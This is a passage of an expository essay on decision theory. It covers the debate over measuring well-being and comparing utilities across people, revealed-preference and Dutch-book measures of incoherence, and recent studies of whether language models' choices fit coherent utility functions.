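The philosopher Hilary Greaves offers a better defence in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Someone storing cubic packages might ask whether a package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but if it means twice the volume, a doorway about 1.26 times as wide is enough. People agree about which of two cubes is bigger, but the way they use the word "big" doesn't settle what "twice as big" means.

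Greaves tentatively concludes that before the 1940s, people could say which of two lives went better, but their use of the word "well-being" didn't determine by how much. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise, as physicists did when relativity forced them to choose between two meanings of "mass", and he didn't overlook an established scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested something similar, observing that temperature was only an ordering until thermometry restricted the scales that could represent it.

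If Sen is right, it should be possible to specify some other scale. Greaves finds three attempts:

- *Counting steps.* If happiness comes in discrete levels, we could measure the gap between two lives by the number of levels between them. This assumes that well-being is happiness and that there are only finitely many levels between any two.
- *Looking in the brain.* If happiness turned out to depend on, say, how often certain neurons fire, we could use the firing rate. Nobody knows whether there is any such quantity.
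- *Adding up parts of a life.* If health, housing and education each contributed to a life independently of the others, we could derive a scale from how people trade them off, much as we derive utilities from gambles. But the contributions aren't independent, since a big house may be worth less to someone too ill to leave one room.

None of these is ready to use, which supports Greaves. Still, people often make judgments of size without thinking about gambles. Priya might say that curing her back would make more difference to her life than curing her ear and her eczema together, and mean something definite by it. To the extent that such judgments are stable, Harsanyi's choice of scale could be wrong. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, also remained unconvinced by a defence based on the formal theory of measurement. He accepted that John Broome and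 Mathias Risse had pointed out a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but thought their proposal was inadequate on normative grounds.

Neither Sen nor Greaves claims that the axioms themselves identify utility with well-being. Sen thinks we need evidence for the identification, and Greaves thinks we can adopt it as a definition.

### Putting two agents on one scale

Greaves accepts a separate objection to Harsanyi. Harsanyi's sum works only with suitable units for each person, but Ann's and Ben's rankings don't determine how a unit for one compares with a unit for the other. He can claim at most a *weighted* sum, with unknown weights.

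The weights can decide the result. Suppose Ann and Ben have to choose one of four options together:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Options c and d are dominated, because b is better for Ann and at least as good for Ben. But neither a nor b dominates the other. If Ben's units count for more than 0.95 times as much as Ann's, b has the larger total, and if they count for less, a does. We could multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and she would still make the same choices in every situation, so her coherence doesn't determine which case holds.

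One common rule gives everyone the same *range* by setting each person's best option to 1 and their worst to 0. The table already uses this scale. The totals are 1 for a and 1.05 for b, so the rule selects b.

Another rule gives everyone the same *variance*, which is the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. Ann's variance is about 0.18 and Ben's is 0.25. To make both equal to 1, we divide each person's utilities by the square root of their variance, about 0.43 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Option a then scores 2.35 and b scores 2.12, so this rule selects a.

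### The case for equal ranges

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that equal ranges are the only possible choice if utility measures only how well someone's preferences are satisfied. If Ann and Ben are each at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any satisfaction, so neither can have less than the other. The same reasoning makes them equal at the top. Hausman's rankings cover everything a person has conceived of, not a menu of four options. He thought the rule so morally implausible that we should stop identifying welfare with satisfied preferences. His argument seems to assume what it sets out to prove, because it treats satisfaction as a fraction of the distance from bottom to top.

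The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong defends equal ranges on formal grounds in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Duplicating an option doesn't change anyone's best or worst option, but it can change the variance. If we add a second copy of *a*, which the variance rule had selected, *a* scores 2.07 and *b* scores 2.14, so the rule now selects *b*.

Irrelevant information causes a similar problem. Suppose Ann chooses between left and right, which have utilities of 1 and 0 for her. Her variance is 1/4. Now suppose she first sees whether a form is printed in red or blue ink, with equal chances. The ink doesn't matter to her, but she now has four policies, such as "left if red, right if blue", with expected utilities of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Her range is still 1, but her variance has fallen to 1/8. To restore it, the rule multiplies her utilities by about 1.4, so she gains influence relative to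 Ben if he cares only about some other decision that the ink doesn't affect.

A defender of equal variances could reply that two copies of an option should share the weight of one, and so should policies that differ only in their response to ink. But then we need a way to weight options before we can compare people, and coherence doesn't provide one.

The range rule has its own weakness, because it ignores everything between the extremes. If Ann learns of a fifth option that is a hundred times as good for her as a, her preferences among the other four will hardly count, even if nobody would ever select the fifth. Sen noted that other rules look equally fair. For example, we could give everyone's worst option 0 and make each person's utilities add up to 1. Armstrong himself finds it most natural to equalise the distance between a person's average option and their best, since improving on a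 random choice is an agent's job. These rules disagree too:

| What the rule makes equal | Score of a | Score of b | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1 | 1.05 | b |
| Variance | 2.35 | 2.12 | a |
| Sum, with the worst at 0 | 0.95 | 0.55 | a |
| Best minus average | 1.36 | 2.07 | b |

### The case for equal variances

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that giving everyone's utilities the same variance comes closest to giving everyone an "equal say". Ann cares almost entirely about one option, while Ben likes half of the menu and dislikes the other half. If their utilities have the same range, Ben's vary more across the options and so have more effect on the totals.

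We can measure this effect by the correlation between each person's utilities and the totals, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. With equal ranges, the correlation is 0.34 for Ann and 0.60 for Ben. With equal variances, it is 0.47 for both, because the sum of two utility functions with equal variances always correlates equally with each.

Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors make "equal say" precise in two ways and look for axioms that lead to each rule. Reasonable axioms under one approach can lead to equal ranges, equal variances or a third rule based on distances from the median. Under the other, they can lead to equal variances or a rule based on the average difference between two options. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors tentatively prefer equal variances because it is the only rule that appears under both. This is a reason to take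 the rule seriously, but someone who doesn't already want everyone to have an equal say has no reason to accept the axioms.

Armstrong, who worked on the same project, thought no rule was clearly better than the others in every way. He also points out that all of them can reward lying. Under the variance rule, Ben can get b instead of a by pretending not to care about c. Under the range rule, Ann can turn a narrow defeat into a tie by pretending that b is worthless to her.

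### Where coherence does restrict the rule

A single person faces the same problem if they are unsure which moral theory is right and want to weigh each theory's verdict by how likely they think it is. Suppose three theories seem equally likely and rank three options as follows:

- Theory 1 ranks A above B and B above C.
- Theory 2 ranks B above C and C above A.
- Theory 3 ranks C above A and A above B.

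If the person rescales the theories separately for each choice, every theory gets the same weight whenever there are only two options. They choose A over B because two of the three theories favour it. For the same reason, they choose B over C and C over A, so a money pump can exploit them. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors show that every rule of this type leads to cycles if we apply it separately to each decision. They therefore recommend fixing the scale once, using the average range or variance over all the menus the person might face.

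This removes the cycles whichever rule the person uses. But the person now also has to assign probabilities to facing different menus, and people who assign different probabilities will get different scales.

Leaving the theories on their original scales is no more neutral. Suppose someone is 99% confident that we should maximise average well-being and 1% confident that we should maximise the total, and can create either one person with a well-being of 10 or a thousand people with a well-being of 1 each. Creating one person scores 10 under both theories. Creating a thousand has an expected score of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 10.99, so it comes out ahead even though they are 99% confident in the theory that favours creating one person.

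The zero point also matters when the number of people varies. If the same people exist whatever we do, adding a constant to everyone's utility raises every total equally. But if we subtract 2 from everyone's well-being in this example, one person contributes 8 and a thousand people contribute −1,000, so the theory that favours the larger total now favours creating one person. To use such totals, we need to know which lives are worth zero, and preferences among gambles don't determine that.

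### Using money to fix the scale

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested giving an extra dollar the same value under every theory, so that the weights wouldn't depend on remote possibilities such as the best and worst conceivable policies. If the same rule were used to compare people, it would favour the rich, because they will pay more for the same improvement. For example, Sam's getting a better pizza topping would count about a hundred times as much if he had $10,000 as if he had $100.

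The rule can fail in a different way when comparing theories. Some theories may place no value on dollars, so the commenter proposed using a small share of everything a person owns instead. But suppose, according to one theory, each extra dollar spent on its cause does less good than the last. If we spend less on that cause, an extra dollar does more good there. To keep the value of a dollar equal across theories, we must then reduce the theory's weight, so we spend even less on the cause. The commenter noticed that this continues until we spend nothing on it.

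## How incoherence is measured in practice

Even if we can't use dollars to compare two people, we can use them to measure how much one person has wasted. Shopping is convenient to study because we can work out from the prices what else the shopper could have bought with the same money.

Suppose Alice buys fruit on two days. On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and she buys 1 apple and 2 oranges. On Friday, apples cost $2 and oranges cost $1, and she buys 2 apples and 1 orange. She spends $5 each time, but on each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $4. If she always wants more fruit, her first purchase suggests that she prefers Monday's basket, and her second suggests that she prefers Friday's.

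### Afriat's theorem

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat worked out exactly when a finite record of purchases fits a utility function. Basket A is *revealed preferred* to basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, or if a chain of such purchases leads from A to B. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the shopper never bought B when A was cheaper. Afriat's theorem says that the purchases satisfy GARP if and only if there is a utility function that rises with the amounts bought and ranks every purchase as the best the shopper could afford.

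In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews, or Andrews (2026), gives an equivalent test that uses numbers. We look for a utility u and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for any two purchases s and t

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s at t's prices − cost of basket t at t's prices).

Here λₜ is the value of an extra dollar to the shopper at purchase t. On Monday, Friday's basket was $1 cheaper than Monday's, so Friday's basket must have a lower utility. On Friday, Monday's basket was $1 cheaper than Friday's, so Monday's basket must have a lower utility, and no numbers satisfy both conditions.

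The theorem relies on the shopper always wanting more of something. Otherwise she could be indifferent between all baskets, and any purchases would fit.

It also assumes that she can rank every pair of baskets. Alice could have bought 3 apples and 1 orange for her $5 on Monday, and 1 apple and 3 oranges for her $5 on Friday. If she can't rank either of these baskets against what she bought, and fruit rots within days, she has broken GARP without following a dominated strategy. If fruit keeps, she has wasted money whether or not she can rank the baskets, because she got only 3 of each fruit for her $10 when she could have had 4 of each.

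### Two measures of waste

GARP only tests whether a shopper is consistent. To measure how inconsistent she is, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) proposed the *money pump index* in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*. The index adds up how much more each basket in a cycle of purchases cost than the next one would have cost at the same prices, then divides by total spending. For Alice, this is ($1 + $1)/$10, or 20%. An imaginary trader could make that $2 by buying each basket at the prices where it cost $4 and selling it to her at the prices where she paid $5.

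Afriat had already proposed an *efficiency index*, which measures how much waste we must overlook to make the purchases consistent. We multiply each budget by a number e before working out what else the shopper could have afforded, and the index is the highest e at which the contradiction disappears. At e = 0.8, Alice's $5 counts as $4, exactly the price of the other basket, so her index is 0.8.

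The two measures can disagree. Suppose someone spends $5 on basket A when basket B costs $4.90, and later spends $5 on B when A costs $2. The money pump index is ($0.10 + $3)/$10, or 31%. But the efficiency index is 0.98, because reducing each budget by just over 2% makes B unaffordable in the first purchase, which breaks the cycle.

Not every profitable trade of this kind reveals an inconsistency. Suppose a shopper buys one bag of coffee at $5, gets a pay rise, and then buys three bags at $6. A trader who sold her the coffee both times, and bought each batch at the price she paid for the other, would lose $1 on the first sale and gain $3 on the second, making $2 overall. But she bought more at a higher price only because she had become richer. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) therefore distinguishes two kinds of money pump, which correspond to two kinds of utility maximisation.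 Counting the coffee trade as exploitation assumes that a dollar was worth the same to her before and after the pay rise.

### Supermarket shoppers

Echenique and colleagues applied their index to the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods, partly to reduce the effect of stockpiling. With 26 periods there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so they checked only those with up to four purchases. In a later comment on the paper, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that the average and median index are hard to compute for large datasets.

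Of the 494 households, 396 broke GARP at least once. Their average index was about 6%, or $12.80 at the average monthly food bill of $213. This loss applies only to inconsistent purchases. The 26 periods allow 325 pairwise comparisons, and the typical household was inconsistent in only two of them.

Even these violations may not be real. The data contain shelf prices, but some shoppers used coupons and so paid less than the recorded price. Echenique and colleagues tested whether errors of this size could explain the violations, and couldn't rule it out for any of them. Their test tends to miss real violations, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5% of the violations were too big for price errors to explain. Changing tastes could also look like inconsistency. If people want more ice cream in summer, for example, we might expect larger violations between summer and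 winter than between winter and spring, but the average index was 1.5% for the first pair and 2.2% for the second.

Passing the test is also weak evidence of good decisions, because people who choose badly can pass it. If one budget can buy everything another can and more, two choices that each spend the full budget can't break GARP. Echenique and colleagues simulated households that divided their actual budgets among the goods at random, and only three or four of the 494 broke GARP. Random spending can pass because someone who spends a random share of their budget on coffee gets less coffee when the price goes up, as a sensible shopper usually would.

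### Choosing between two accounts

An experimenter can choose budgets that make inconsistency easier to detect. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) did this in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with participants from 1,182 Dutch households, according to *Who is rational?* (2011), a blog post about the working paper. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue and a red account, and a computer randomly varied the exchange rate between them.

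Choi and colleagues found that participants whose consistency scores were one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth. The relationship remained after they controlled for other possible influences. But whatever makes someone consistent in an experiment may also help them earn or save, so the correlation doesn't show that incoherence itself costs people money.

A high score doesn't mean that someone chose well, either. Suppose a fair coin decides which account pays out, and someone always puts everything in the blue account. They score perfectly, because their choices maximise a utility function that counts only blue tokens. But when the budget buys 60 blue tokens or 100 red ones, choosing red would give the same chance of a larger prize. GARP can't detect this mistake because it doesn't use the probabilities. Choosing blue also isn't a dominated strategy in the strict sense,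 because it pays more if the coin selects the blue account.

### How incoherent are someone's betting prices?

We can measure the size of a Dutch book in a similar way. Someone who pays 60 cents for a $1 ticket on heads and 70 cents for one on tails is certain to lose 30 cents. If they buy ten of each, they lose $3, but their prices are no more incoherent. We therefore have to divide the loss by some measure of the size of the bets.

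In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) consider three ways to measure the size of a single bet and two ways to combine several bets. Applied to the two tickets, they give these rates of loss:

| Size of each bet | Add the two sizes | Take the larger size |
|---|---|---|
| The most the buyer can lose | 0.30/1.30 = 23% | 0.30/0.70 = 43% |
| The most the seller can lose | 0.30/0.70 = 43% | 0.30/0.40 = 75% |
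| The ticket's face value | 0.30/2.00 = 15% | 0.30/1.00 = 30% |

All six rates describe the same person, but the choice of rate can also change which of two people seems more incoherent. Suppose Bill pays 40 cents for a $1 ticket on each horse in a three-horse race, and Carol pays 55 and 60 cents for $1 tickets on the two sides of a coin. Bill loses more as a share of what they spend (17% to Carol's 13%), but Carol loses more as a share of the tickets' face value (7.5% to Bill's 6.7%).

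Schervish and colleagues find that measures of incoherence based on face value have somewhat better mathematical properties, while the others are easier to interpret as money set aside to cover a bet. They don't settle on one measure. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* argues that one Dutch book measure works best, along with a corresponding measure of the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities.

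These measures also apply to people who never quote betting odds. Suppose a statistician wants to know whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses a test with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting 0. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1, this test is best for someone who initially gives 0 a probability of 0.76, but if the standard deviation is 2, it is best for someone who starts at 0.67. The precision of the instrument shouldn't affect the initial probability. Schervish and colleagues turn the statistician's preferences between tests into bets, and show that the largest sure loss is about 8% of the most the statistician could lose on the separate bets.

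### Language models with budgets and probabilities

Researchers have also tested large language models. Andrews describes a 2023 study in which Chen and co-authors asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in decisions about risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than people's in comparable experiments. The budget served as the unit, so a low score would have meant the same kind of waste as Alice's. However, each task had only two goods and there were few budgets, so the test may not have been very demanding. Andrews also cites a later finding that models were much less consistent when told to act as a specialist, such as an economist.

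For probabilities, Andrews proposes asking a model about logically related events and calculating the largest sure profit a bettor could make from its answers, per dollar of total face value. On this measure, the person with the coin tickets would score 15%. Developers could use such scores in training without knowing the right answers, though Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could still have terrible goals. Andrews also describes a 2025 study by Paleka and co-authors that found substantial inconsistencies in forecasts, even from models that reason at length before answering. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

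### Utilities from forced choices

Most recent studies of models' preferences don't use budgets. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question and showed each pair in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose each outcome.

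Mazeika and colleagues then fitted utilities to these probabilities. They treated the utility of each outcome as random, with a mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. Larger models' choices fitted better, and fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest ones. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes.

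These results show how well a utility function fits the models' answers. The models were not offered a series of trades, and they had nothing to lose. The utilities also have no external unit, because the formula measures the distance between outcomes relative to the randomness in the answers. If a model picks A over B every time, the utilities of A and B will be far apart, even if the model would give up almost nothing to get A instead of B.

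This makes the study's best-known result hard to interpret. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives in different countries, fitted a curve to the utilities for each country, and calculated how many lives in one were worth as much as one life in another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with two rating scales, and GPT-4o consistently valued lives equally when the scale had a neutral midpoint but ranked the countries when it didn't.

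*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked what they preferred, and even the most decisive model gave one of these answers 48% of the time. The first sounds like a tie and the second more like a preferential gap, but to tell them apart we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the model then prefers it. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a tie and a gap may look the same if a model can answer only "A" or "B".

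Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) did vary the options, in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improved. The pass rates for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

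| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped more than model size. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure, and seven unrelated numbers would come out in the right order only about once in 5,000 tries. But a model that rejects every version of an outcome, however attractive, passes automatically. The failures suggest preferences that someone could exploit, but Ajayi and colleagues didn't try to do so.

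Other studies also find partial coherence. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Andrews reports that violations were widespread but less common when models reasoned for longer. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) gave five models sets of moral dilemmas. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of 60 sets, but the model followed its ranking at least nine times out of ten in only 8 sets.

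It is also unclear whether these results hold for a model in general or only in the setting tested. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that earlier studies tested only incidental changes, such as reordering the options, and not changes to the model's task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

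A good fit to a utility function may also come partly from the method. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reads utilities directly from the scores a model assigns to possible one-word answers when choosing between investments. The model turns these scores into probabilities by a formula that economists use for noisy choices, so any single menu fits a utility function automatically, and only comparisons between menus can reveal incoherence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) converts the amounts in a range of economic choice tasks to a common scale of tokens and estimates models' preferences while allowing for random errors. Allowing for errors is reasonable, but almost any choices will fit if the allowance is large enough.

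In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision. They then estimate how bad the model must consider each kind of mistake to be for the decision to make sense. Andrews notes that in earlier work by Yamin and co-authors, models' stated probabilities didn't fully explain their choices.

### Would a model give anything up?

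Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Chadwick and co-authors that comes closer to the original argument. The study found that an exploiter could build Dutch books from models' inconsistent probabilities and money pumps from their cyclic preferences.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used dollars as the unit in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes in flights, apartments or hotels, and asked how much that person would pay for each option. They also asked what price change would make the person indifferent between two options. Suppose a model's answers are $400 for flight A, $300 for flight B, and a $60 discount on B to make the person indifferent. A program that traded on these answers could buy A for $400, swap it for B and $60, and sell B for $300, losing $40.

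Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind, which remained after they averaged over repeated answers. No single set of dollar values fitted all the answers. The researchers measured the gap between the answers and the best-fitting values, and didn't carry out any trades. They also assumed that a dollar is always worth the same to the person, which is less plausible for rent than for a hotel room. The models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the results don't show whether a model has coherent preferences of its own.

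*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. It first fitted utilities to the forced choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94% of the choices set aside for testing. According to *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post that appears to describe the same experiment, measuring effort required tasks on which models don't already do their best. Telling models to make their best effort didn't improve their scores on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, but it did improve their persuasive essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations.

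As the paper's title indicates, the models' stated preferences didn't work as incentives on these tasks. Effort was the measuring stick, and the models didn't seem to try harder to get what they had said they preferred. Perhaps they didn't believe the rewards were real, or effort isn't something they want to avoid. But if a model won't give up anything to get what it prefers, it doesn't fit the assumption behind money pumps that an agent will pay a small amount for something it prefers.
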